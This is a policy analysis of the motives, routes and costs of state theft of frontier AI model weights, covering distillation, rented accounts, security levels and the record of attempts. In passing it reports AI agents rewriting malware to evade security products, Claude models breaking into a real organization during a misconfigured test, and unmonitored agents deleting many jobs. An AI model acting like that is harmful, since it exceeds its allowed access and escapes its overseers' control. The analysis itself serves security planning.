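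Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research, using a separate set of hacking tasks, estimated about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the cyber lag of the newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months.

All these figures compare an open model with earlier closed models. A thief needs to know how long it will take an open model to match the closed model they could steal today. That wait equals the measured lag only if both kinds of model improve steadily, and closed models didn't in 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its measured lag doesn't predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

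By July open models had only partly caught up. Woodward and Rogoyski report results from a harder test than the simulated network. Models had to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine. The most capable closed models achieved this on about 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, never did. Open models can therefore be only a few months behind on average but much further behind in a skill that matters to spies.

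Any intelligence service can still do a great deal with free models, without stealing anything. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users, and turn them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

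### Copying a model by questioning it

A state or company that doesn't want to wait can try distillation. On 8 September 2026, the US agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

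Moonshot allegedly used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train its Kimi K2 and K3 models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. US agencies also disputed DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million, saying it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation, as reported in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. If they are right, that figure is poor evidence of how cheaply a country can build a strong model alone.

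Developers have trouble stopping this because the requests look like those of ordinary customers. The companies allegedly spread them over many accounts, cloud platforms and resellers, and switched routes automatically when an American developer blocked one. Lawfare reports that in February Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Chinese labs across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account, which a busy programmer might also reach.

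The agencies assessed that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The Next Web points out that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them, while CyberScoop says the agencies believe the government tacitly encouraged them. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation about Kimi K3 and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to the summary accompanying CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

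Whether a company or the state ordered a theft matters more for sanctions than for the theft's value. If a Chinese company has a distilled model, the Chinese state can probably use it. Just Security warns that the copied abilities could end up in military and intelligence systems through China's policy of military-civil fusion, which joins civilian and military technology.

Distillation copies only part of a model, though. The student model learns from the original's answers, and developers usually hide the full reasoning behind them. The agencies described attempts to recover some of that reasoning by prompting a model to imagine and narrate how it reached an answer. They also advised developers who suspect distillation to alter their models' answers subtly, which would make the copied data less useful. White House science office head Michael Kratsios claimed only that the resulting models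 "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

If the agencies are right that distillation is at the core of these companies' strategy, distillation probably helps explain why free models are only a few months behind. Better defenses against it would then slow the free models down and make stolen weights more valuable. An American developer that kept distillers out of its accounts but left its weights at SL3 might push a determined state toward theft.

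### Renting the model

States already get a lot of use out of ordinary accounts. A Russian espionage group used Claude at every stage of its operations, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic thinks the group is consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian hacking group.

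The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and defense companies. It stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rewrote any detected malware until the products no longer caught it.

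The group did all of that without stealing weights, which supports the skeptics' argument that states can rent what they need. But the case also shows how exposed a renter is. Anthropic saw enough to publish one operator's online nickname, the names of the group's tools and many details of its targets. It then disrupted the operation and shared intelligence with the authorities.

Renters may also be limited to weaker models. Anthropic found misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but, apart from one case of distillation, none of its stronger Fable and Mythos models. It says safeguards greatly reduce the stronger models' ability to do harmful hacking tasks. Anthropic may have missed some misuse, so this is only moderate evidence that the safeguards work. If they do, stealing Mythos would give a state's hackers capabilities that they couldn't get by renting it.

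Some work is also too secret for a rented model. An intelligence service would be unlikely to upload its agents' reports, or a software vulnerability it was saving for a war, to an American company's servers. It could run an open-weight model on its own machines instead, but not the best closed model. A foreign customer can also lose access overnight, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026.

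### Building with stolen research

A state with good engineers might prefer to steal algorithmic insights and train its own model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a study of language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a state that obtained a full year's worth of new methods could train an equally good model with about a third of the computing power.

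A real thief would probably gain less. AI companies published much of their research in those years, and rivals discovered some of the rest independently. The thief would also need months to apply what it had learned and train a model.

But insights are easier to steal than weights. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that using human sources and other methods besides hacking was highly feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs. The main defense is compartmentalization, dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the two highest security levels, this could involve shielded offices and limits on researchers' travel and communication, which would disrupt daily work more than guarding weights does.

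A developer might protect its weights at SL4 but its insights only at SL2, a combination that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider reasonable in some circumstances. China could then steal the insights and use them to train its own model, because it has the engineers and at least some of the chips. Protecting the weights at SL4 would then deny China only the advantage of having a finished model immediately. A country that can't train frontier models couldn't use the insights this way, so the same protection would deny it much more.

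### What only the weights give

A thief can use the model without being monitored, refused or cut off by the developer, and can retrain it freely, for instance on captured documents or the thief's own collection of software flaws. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the same freedom, but a thief has it with a better model, possibly one that no outsider has ever used.

| Route | How good the model is | Who can watch or stop its use | Main drawback |
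|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | About four months behind overall; four to seven months behind on hacking | Nobody | Weaker at some of the hardest tasks |
| Distillation | Depends on how much the student learns | The developer can block the questioning, but not the finished copy | Works only on models that outsiders can question |
| Rented account | As good as the best released model, but with safeguards | The developer | Exposure, refusals and sudden loss of access |
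| Stolen insights | Depends on the state's engineers and chips | Nobody | Takes months and many chips for training |
| Stolen weights | As good as the best model the thief can reach, including internal ones | Nobody | Goes out of date unless the thief returns |

A thief could also improve its own country's models by training them on the stolen model's output. It could ask as many questions as its chips allowed and read the model's full reasoning, with no developer altering the answers. Some of the benefit would remain after the stolen model became obsolete. No public evidence shows how large that benefit would be, but the effort that Chinese companies have allegedly put into distilling models without access to their weights suggests they would value it.

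### Internal models

Renting and distillation work only on models that outsiders can query. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, therefore treats a developer's internal models as the most valuable ones to steal. Companies keep each major model internal for months before release, and they have a reason to hold back one that speeds up research, since selling access would help competitors. A state that waits for release and then steals the model remains a fast follower. To reach the frontier, it has to take the weights "hot off the GPU racks", meaning straight from the chips that trained them.

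The commentary's example was an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. When the commentary came out in August 2025, OpenAI did not plan to release the model for months.

Anthropic's Model 2, which the company's own staff used heavily, is a more recent case. Anthropic told Axios in August 2026 that Model 2 was one of many exploratory models it trains without intending to release them. No foreign company or spy could distill or rent it, so stealing it was the only way to get it.

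This advantage can be modest. Model 2, for example, was a smaller step forward than Mythos. An unreleased model no longer offers an advantage once its developer or a competitor sells a better one. Companies also need customers, so they can't keep every good model to themselves.

In 2026, though, fear of misuse gave developers another reason to hold models back, as OpenAI did when it slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra. Such delays give defenders time to fix flaws, a period AI Frontiers calls an "adaptation buffer", but they also lengthen the time in which a thief could have a model that nobody else outside the company has. A developer that delays a release for safety therefore has more reason to guard the weights while it waits.

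An outsider can sometimes reach an internal model without its weights. According to AI Frontiers, in July 2025 an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. But a company can revoke leaked access once it notices the mistake, while it can't take back a copy of the weights.

### The limit set by chips

A thief needs enough chips to run the model, but how many depends on the job. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights. If each weight takes up one byte, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes. If an AI chip has 140 gigabytes of memory, the thief needs 20 chips to hold one copy, plus more for the text the model is working on. Most governments could afford that many.

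An intelligence service that picks its hacking targets carefully doesn't need a giant data center to run a stolen model, and a small cluster might be enough. When AISI ran Opus 4.6 against its simulated network, an attempt that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 at Anthropic's prices, so a thousand attempts would cost $85,000. Those prices don't show how many chips the service would need, and a real operation might use far more tokens.

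Replacing large numbers of workers or researchers with a stolen model would take many more chips. In an invented example, if 32 chips can run one copy of the model for 50 AI agents at a time, a state would need 64,000 chips to run 100,000 agents at once. More efficient software could greatly reduce the number of chips needed, but that number would still grow with the number of agents.

China has a lot of computing power, though less than the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the two countries together control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI. Training runs give a rough idea of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, and Moonshot may have chosen a smaller run for reasons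 other than a shortage of computing power. Still, the estimate fits the claim by Anthropic's Chhabra that China lags meaningfully only in computing power.

AI Frontiers warns that if China stole a model that could automate research, its energy supply and willingness to build could reverse the global balance of technological power. China would also need enough chips, because more power stations can't make up for a chip shortage.

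A stolen model would still be useful to China despite the chip shortage. Chinese companies and agencies already run AI on the chips they have. If the stolen model were about the same size as the one it replaced, they could swap it in and get better work, though not more of it, from the same machines. The gain would be smaller if the stolen model were much larger than Chinese ones or if engineers struggled to adapt it to Chinese-made chips.

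A country with few chips could use a stolen model on its most valuable targets but not to transform its economy. North Korea, for example, might gain a lot in hacking but almost nothing in AI research.

### How many months a theft gains

The length of the thief's head start depends on three periods:

m = a + e − s

Here a is the number of months from the stolen model's release until a free model catches up with it, e is the number of months before release that the thief takes the weights, and s is the time the thief needs to put them to use. The result, m, is the number of months in which the thief has a better model than it could have got for free.

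Suppose a is four months, in line with Epoch AI's average lag, and the thief needs one month to get the model running. A thief who steals the model on the day of release gains three months, and one who steals it three months before release gains six. The table adds cases with a seven-month lag, the top of the range for hacking.

| What the thief takes | Catch-up time after release (a) | Months before release (e) | Setup time (s) | Head start (m) |
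|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model on its release day | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| The same model while still internal | 4 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| A model three months after release | 4 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| A model for hacking, on its release day | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| A model for hacking, while still internal | 7 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

Apart from the lags, these numbers are assumptions. The figure of one month for setup is based on the thief already having the chips and knowing the model's architecture. The calculation also relies on past lags, but open models might take much longer to match a sudden jump like that of Mythos. The true lag is also longer if public tests make open models look better than they are. If the lag were eight months, a thief who stole the model on release day would gain seven months.

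For tasks that the developer allows, a state that can rent the model gains no time by stealing it on release day. It does gain privacy, freedom from refusals and security against being cut off. If it steals the model three months before release, it also gets a two-month head start over renters.

A thief with lasting access to the developer's network can stay ahead of the public until someone removes it, if it steals each new model three months before release and puts it to use within a month. But it has to be inside the network before each model is finished. For released models, a developer that finds intruders quickly can eliminate the head start even if it can't prevent every theft.

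### When a few months matter

A head start matters most when the thief can use it to do something that others can't undo later. In hacking, that means exploiting flaws before defenders fix them and staying inside the victims' networks after the stolen model is out of date.

The value of a head start in a military crisis depends mostly on timing. Suppose a crisis in which a better model would matter occurs about once every ten years, at an unpredictable moment. The chance that one falls within a given three-month head start is about 2.5 percent, and within a six-month one about 5 percent. A state that only wants to be ready for a crisis therefore gains little from one theft, but these odds don't apply to a state that plans to start the crisis, because it can choose when.

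The gain in AI research is harder to judge. At the 1.35-fold research speed calculated earlier, a three-month head start would give the thief only about one extra month of progress, and less if its researchers already had help from its own models or free ones. But a model that could do almost all the research on its own would let the thief make years of progress in the same three months, provided it had enough chips.

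For many other uses, a head start of a few months hardly matters. A weapons program that takes ten years won't finish noticeably sooner because its engineers got a better programming assistant in March instead of June. Nor does a head start help much with most office work or with routine spying that free models already do well. The gain is also small if the state needs half a year to approve the new model and train its staff, since free models may have caught up by then.

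The length of the head start also affects the choice between SL4 and SL5. In the earlier invented example, SL4 broke even at $5 billion of damage and the further step to SL5 at $100 billion. If all the damage happened during a three-month head start, it would have to exceed about $1.7 billion a month to justify SL4 and about $33 billion a month to justify SL5. For a six-month head start, the figures are about $0.8 billion and $17 billion.

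A large hacking campaign could plausibly reach the SL4 figures. Only something like automated AI research, a secret way to break encryption or a new biological weapon seems likely to reach the SL5 figures, and a developer would have strong reasons not to release a model that could provide any of these. So if any model of this period warrants SL5, it is probably one that the public can't use.

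## Whether states are trying, and whether the labs could stop them

Protection is worth paying for only if a state might otherwise get the weights, however long the head start. That depends on how often states try to steal them and how well the developers' existing defenses work. The public knows a fair amount about the defenses but very little about the attempts.

### The record of theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by a large international group of experts, found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. None of the leaks that RAND had counted earlier involved a state.

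People have stolen other AI secrets. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who disguised his notes as PDF files, began uploading confidential material to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the indictment put the total at more than 1,000 files. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training models. They would help someone build a data center, but they did not include a model.

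Ding was planning a career in China at the time. A young Chinese technology company offered him a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Later that year he applied to a talent program backed by the Chinese government. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting his company, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

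In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend to benefit a foreign government or know that the theft would do so. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He upheld the trade-secret convictions and in September sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

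The Ding case is weak evidence that China's government is trying to steal AI secrets. The judge considered what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, and he applied to the talent program months later. China could still have benefited from the theft even if its government did not order it.

The case is better evidence about defenses. An employee with ordinary access took secrets from one of the world's richest technology companies, and he was still able to download them to his own computer in December 2023, more than 18 months after his first upload.

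In a more recent case, a few contractors gained access to a frontier model but not its weights. They worked for vendors that label data for Anthropic, and they exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. For about two weeks the key worked for Mythos Preview, without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained the problem within 90 minutes. Nobody took customer data.

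The contractors had something like a rented account with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic could revoke. A state could have got the same access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic admits that before April 2026 a hostile actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi worries most that the contractors might have used the access for distillation.

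There is more direct evidence that states attack technology companies. The Chinese-linked spying campaign that misused Claude in 2025 targeted major technology firms, among others, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. Anthropic said only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. It was highly confident that the Chinese government backed the campaign, but independent agencies had not confirmed this, and China's embassy called it "unfounded speculation". The report on the campaign doesn't say that the hackers were looking for model weights.

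### What the silence shows

If the public knows of no theft of weights by a state, perhaps no state has tried, or states have tried and failed. A state might also have succeeded without anyone noticing, or a developer or government might be keeping a theft secret.

How reassuring the silence is depends on how likely a theft would be to come to light. Let p be someone's estimate, before looking at the public record, of the chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model. Let h be the chance that such a theft would have stayed hidden from the public. If no theft is publicly known, the estimate should become

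p × h / (p × h + 1 − p)

If the probability of a theft was 20 percent before accounting for the lack of reported thefts, that lack lowers it to about 2 percent if only one theft in ten would stay hidden, but only to about 18 percent if nine in ten would.

For thefts by states, h is probably high. RAND's experts thought most serious state attacks stay secret, and a spy agency using a stolen model has strong reason to keep quiet about it.

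Developers can also be slow to notice security incidents. In April 2026, Claude models broke into a real organization's computer systems during a security test, the first of three such incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a misconfigured test environment run by another company. According to a letter from the office of U.S. Rep. Casar, the first incident went undetected for about three months, and Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

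*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the cybersecurity blog rud.is, describes another lapse at Anthropic. AI agents ran unmonitored on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources, and staff found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

Anthropic may watch its weights much more closely than it watched those systems. But a thief who could smuggle out one megabyte per second would need only about 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model.

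Anthropic has disclosed embarrassing failures before, which makes it more likely that it would disclose a theft it knew about. But a government investigating the theft might ask it to say nothing.

Better evidence could help tell the explanations apart:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| No state has tried | Developers and counterintelligence agencies find no suspicious approaches to the systems or people that guard weights | The best attackers may leave no trace |
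| States have tried and failed | Developers have records of blocked break-ins or of spies caught before they reached the weights | A later attempt may have succeeded |
| A state has succeeded unnoticed | Logs show large unexplained transfers, or a source inside a foreign service reports having seen the model | Logs may be incomplete, and sources can lie |
| Someone knows and is keeping it secret | Officials tell Congress in private, or a witness comes forward | A witness may confuse stolen weights with stolen code or a leaked API key |

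In his September 2026 letter, Khanna asked five companies for data on known attempts. Full answers would help distinguish between the first two explanations, but they couldn't rule out a theft the companies had missed.

A foreign model that suddenly resembled a closed American one would raise suspicion of theft, but distillation could also explain the resemblance. A state might also use a stolen model only inside its intelligence service, where outsiders would not see it.

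The quarterly test attacks in Nevo's plan would be more informative. If the testers copied the weights unnoticed, an undetected theft would be much more plausible. If the developer caught them every time, it would be less plausible, at least by attackers no better than the testers.

At least one state had probably tried by late 2026. Intelligence services routinely spy on technology companies, and China's security minister has publicly described two American models as a threat. But the public evidence doesn't show the scale of any attempt, which could range from a few deceptive emails to a large operation lasting years.

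### How good the defenses are

In December 2026, the Financial Times rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, based on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Daily Sabah notes that Reuters could not independently verify the report. newmoney's Greek account of the article adds that the rating describes how well the companies could resist an attack and is not a finding that anyone has stolen a model.

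Brianna Rosen, the former National Security Council official, made much the same judgment on the record. According to Gupta, she said that the two companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considers well below what protection against China requires. Rosen has studied the companies' security practices, but she may have relied on some of the same assessments as the newspaper's sources, so her statement isn't necessarily independent confirmation.

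The rating is close to Thiergart's informal guess in May 2025 that most developers were between SL2 and SL3. If both are right, OpenAI and Anthropic improved their security by less than one level in about a year and a half, while their models improved a great deal.

Neither company disputed the rating in its reported reply. OpenAI said model security is among its main priorities and that it uses several layers of protection, some of them AI-based, according to newsit.gr. Anthropic said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights but needed to invest more against advanced state threats. It called protecting the strongest models a national security matter that requires companies and governments to work together. Rosen also wants government help, including access to classified assessments of the threat.

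According to rud.is's summary of the weight security section in Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. They aren't meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic had already acknowledged in that report that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop such attackers. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and differs from RAND's SL3, although both are aimed mainly at attackers weaker than the leading state services.

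Anthropic had already made this concession in a footnote to its 2025 announcement of ASL-3. The footnote, preserved by AI for Less Suffering, excluded "nation-state threats (other than those using non-novel attack chains)". The standard therefore covers attacks by states only when they use familiar methods. In the same announcement, Anthropic promised to keep improving its limits on outgoing data and its defenses against more sophisticated insiders, but fifteen months later the standard still did not cover such insiders.

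Anthropic markets itself to customers on safety and has little to gain by exaggerating its weaknesses, so its concession is good evidence about Anthropic itself. Its claim about every other developer is weaker evidence, because Anthropic can't inspect their systems and the claim makes its own position look normal.

Anthropic's report lists ten security controls, including limits on outgoing data, a requirement that two people approve access to weights, and a rule that only approved programs may run. RAND recommends similar measures, and some of them would hinder states as well as criminals. But Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of the ten controls and didn't say which six. The redactions may keep useful information from attackers, but they also prevent outsiders from judging how well the controls work.

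The report also gives three reasons why the problem is likely to get worse:

- Anthropic keeps adding computing power from different providers, some with less mature security than others, and each addition gives attackers more places to try.
- AI models are improving faster than defenses, so attackers who use them are becoming more sophisticated.
- Developers are closing off other ways to get a model's abilities, for example by checking customers' identities and blocking distillation, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

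Less is known about Google, which the reported rating does not cover. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security in 11 developers' policies, but a policy can call for anything from basic precautions to SL5. The SL2 plan that Nevo criticized in 2025 was Google DeepMind's stated policy, but the company's actual security may be stronger. Google has long experience defending itself against state hackers, who caused at least one severe breach on RAND's list. The Ding case shows a weakness in how Google protected documents in 2022 and 2023, but it doesn't show how well the company protects weights today.

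The evidence that the labs' defenses fall short of SL4 is fairly strong. Anthropic admits that it can't reliably stop advanced state attackers, and there is no sign that OpenAI can, so a standard operation by a leading intelligence service might succeed.

The record is much weaker evidence about SL5. As long as a standard operation has a good chance of working, a state has little reason to spend up to $1 billion on a top-priority one. Even a complete list of past attempts might therefore include none of the kind SL5 is meant to stop, and their absence wouldn't rule out such an attempt against a developer with SL4.

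### From weak defenses to a decision

Weak defenses show that a theft is possible, but not that preventing it is worth the expense. They raise p₀, the chance of theft under existing security, only if somebody attacks, and they don't change L, the loss if the theft happens. A model that adds almost nothing to what a state can already do isn't worth guarding at SL4, even if stealing it would be easy.

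The number of attempts matters in a less obvious way. If a state makes n attempts and each has a chance s of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success at SL3 and a 2 percent chance at SL4:

| Attempts | Chance of theft at SL3 | Chance of theft at SL4 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
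| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 8 points |
| 5 | 41% | 10% | 31 points |
| 20 | 88% | 33% | 55 points |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 98% | 2 points |

SL4 helps most when states attempt theft a moderate number of times. If they never try, there is nothing to stop, and if they try hundreds of times, one attempt will probably succeed anyway. At 20 attempts, SL4 would be worth $1 billion if a theft did more than about $1.8 billion of damage. With a single attempt, the damage would have to exceed $12.5 billion.

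Real attempts aren't independent. A developer that catches one intruder can fix the flaw that let the intruder in, which makes the next attempt harder. An intruder who gets in unnoticed can use the same opening to steal several models. Stronger defenses may also deter some attempts, a benefit the table leaves out.

The small number of known thefts also does not show that the models have little value. States may be stealing models in secret, or failing because the defenses are better than their ratings. They may also have found easier ways to get what they want, such as distillation. The theft record of 2025 is therefore a poor guide to 2027, when developers may have closed some of these easier routes.

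## What state-level protection costs in money and speed

Stronger security costs a developer money and slows down the people who build and study its models. Hardly anyone has quantified either effect, so the best guide is the list of what a developer would have to buy, build or give up.

### What a developer would have to pay for

The first steps are fairly cheap. In 2024 RAND listed seven measures for frontier developers to prioritize, including keeping every copy of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access to the weights, and hiring outsiders to test the defenses by attacking them. None was in wide use, though RAND thought all seven were feasible within a year.

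State-level protection requires much more:

| Cost | What SL4 needs | What only SL5 needs |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated networks | Isolated storage for the weights, with hardware limits on outgoing data | A network with no outside connection at all |
| Vetted staff with restricted access | Few people able to reach the weights, and checks on those people | Much deeper vetting, intensive monitoring and two people present at all times |
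| Controlled supply chains | Security checks on suppliers | Tight limits on who may supply hardware and software |
| Guarded buildings | Guards and controlled entry where the weights are | Shielded, generally windowless rooms and shielded cabinets for the machines |
| Lost working speed | Delays mainly for people who handle the weights | Delays for most people who work on protected models |

The network entries follow RAND's definitions. The SL4 entries for staff, suppliers and buildings are partly inferred from the attackers SL4 has to stop, since an intelligence service can bribe an employee or tamper with equipment even in a standard operation.

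Isolating the machines that store the weights is mostly an engineering job. Disconnecting the whole network, as SL5 requires, also cuts off customers, so a developer that wanted to keep them would have to run separate data centers for its protected model and the models it sells. Developers in 2026 still need customers, but Thiergart and colleagues expect losing them to matter less once a developer is close to automating AI research, because its best model would then be worth more for research than as a product.

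State-level protection would also have downsides for customers. After U.S. restrictions led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* warned that network defenders could miss a brief chance to fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

SL5's limits on transfers between sites could also be expensive. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites training a model together could exchange updates once a day on physical media. A developer might prefer to build one larger site instead.

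The staff rules in the SL5 draft would require everyone at the company to fill in a disclosure form modeled on the SF-86, the long questionnaire for American security clearances. The company would repeat its checks every 13 to 18 months. People with more access would have to report foreign contacts, accept limits on second jobs and give notice of travel. Those with the highest level of access would also face restrictions after they leave. Some researchers would surely rather work for a competitor without these rules.

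A developer that collected such forms would have to guard them well, because the forms would themselves be worth stealing. In a February 2024 talk, written up as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on Anthropic's security team, described how Chinese state hackers took 22 million records from the American government's vetting system. That system holds the kind of personal information a spy could use for blackmail.

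Controlling the supply chain is hard because developers depend on so much outside software. Nevo notes that a leading AI company's code can run to billions of lines. A developer could write its own replacements, but it would have to hire many engineers, any of whom might be a spy. New software also tends to contain more undiscovered flaws than software that thousands of people have already used, so the developer might get less security than it paid for in the first few years.

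Incoming data is also part of the supply chain. Under the SL5 draft, a developer would hold all outside data in a separate area until it passed automated screening, and staff would review at least a sample of the flagged data. The wait could be long for a company that trains on huge datasets.

### The published figures

Nevo puts the cost of full-scale SL5 data centers at tens of billions of dollars. He gives no breakdown and doesn't say how much computing power the money would buy. By comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. If "tens of billions" means $20 billion to $90 billion, the cost is roughly 3 to 12 percent of that amount.

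That makes SL5 look affordable for the industry as a whole, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic could afford it, since they are not among the four. Under Nevo's plan, the government would own the sites, so the companies might not pay for most of the construction.

Nevo's figure may also overstate the cost of security if it includes chips and power equipment, much of which a developer would have bought for an ordinary data center anyway. For example, if a secure site costs $40 billion and an ordinary one with the same computing power costs $30 billion, the security costs $10 billion.

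Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of the total budget of an AI company or division. He admitted that he didn't have a well-calibrated estimate, and his figure is nearly three years old. It also can't be checked against Nevo's, which covers only data centers. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for SL4, the level that matters most for the models of 2026.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) offers a little evidence on value for money. More than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society scored possible projects by importance and by cost-effectiveness. Tamper-resistant hardware to hold the weights ranked among the ten most important. The six most cost-effective projects were cheaper ones, such as shared guides, incident response plans and specifications for test attacks.

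Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells test attacks to AI developers and could benefit from some of the recommendations. But the ranking comes from the experts' scores, and independent reviewers checked the work for bias. The ranking is a reason to do the cheap projects first, but it doesn't show that the expensive ones are poor value.

### How much slower research would be

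According to Gupta, the isolation and access limits that stronger protection requires could slow the development and improvement of models. Brianna Rosen, the former National Security Council official, thinks the delay would be large enough to matter commercially. In World Journal's fuller account, she said that companies would become less competitive and pay a real economic cost. Rosen wants stronger protection, so she has no obvious reason to exaggerate its drawbacks.

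She didn't give a percentage, and no one seems to have published a measurement of how much research speed a developer would lose at SL4 or SL5. Aschenbrenner used his 10 percent figure to make an argument. Any number will be a guess until a developer tries SL4 and reports what happened.

A simple formula shows what a guess has to assume. If a share w of the research work takes k times as long as before, while the rest is unaffected, research slows by

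1 − 1 / (1 + w(k − 1))

The share of work affected by security rules matters as much as how much the rules slow each affected task. If the rules double the time needed for 5 percent of the work, research slows by about 5 percent, compared with 20 percent if they double it for a quarter of the work.

SL4 could plausibly be near the lower figure because few employees need direct access to the weights. SL5 would affect far more people, who would have to work inside the isolated network and follow its rules all day.

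How much security slows research also depends on what a developer wants to keep secret. The *Security Forecast* from the AI 2027 forecasting project splits RAND's scale in two, with one set of levels for weights and another for algorithmic secrets. Guarding algorithmic secrets as well as weights would slow research further, because some researchers would waste time on problems their colleagues had already solved.

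Automation could reduce the delay. Thiergart and colleagues would let AI models run their own experiments in confined parts of the isolated network, using code that hasn't been through full human review. If AI did most of the research there, rules that slow people down would delay the work less. Nobody knows whether the confinement would be strong enough.

### Slower safety research

Security would also slow AI safety research, perhaps more than other research. Safety researchers look for signs that a model would deceive people, and they build monitors to catch it if it tries. Much of this work is trial and error on the most capable model available. Strong security limits how many people may use that model, which also makes it harder for outsiders to check the developer's claims.

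Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behavior by examining its internal calculations. It needs direct access to the weights, so at SL5 it would have to take place inside the weight enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding there and require the company to test and digitally sign every program before anyone could run it.

Suppose an experiment takes half an hour, and each one depends on the result of the last. A researcher can run 16 in an eight-hour day. If approval adds 90 minutes to each experiment, the researcher can run only four. The same 90 minutes would lengthen a three-week training run by less than half a percent. A developer could therefore keep training new models at nearly full speed while its exploratory safety research slowed to a quarter of its previous pace.

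That example is close to the worst case. Researchers could test some ideas on older or smaller models first, and the company could approve a set of standard tools in advance. But some behavior appears only in the strongest models, and researchers might not be allowed to take large results out of an enclave because the data could reveal too much about the weights.

Weak security also reduces safety. Ladish argued that a state under enough pressure to steal a model would be unlikely to use it cautiously, so the developer's safety work might do nothing to restrain the stolen copy. A developer that expects to lose its lead to theft also has less time for safety work before releasing its next model.

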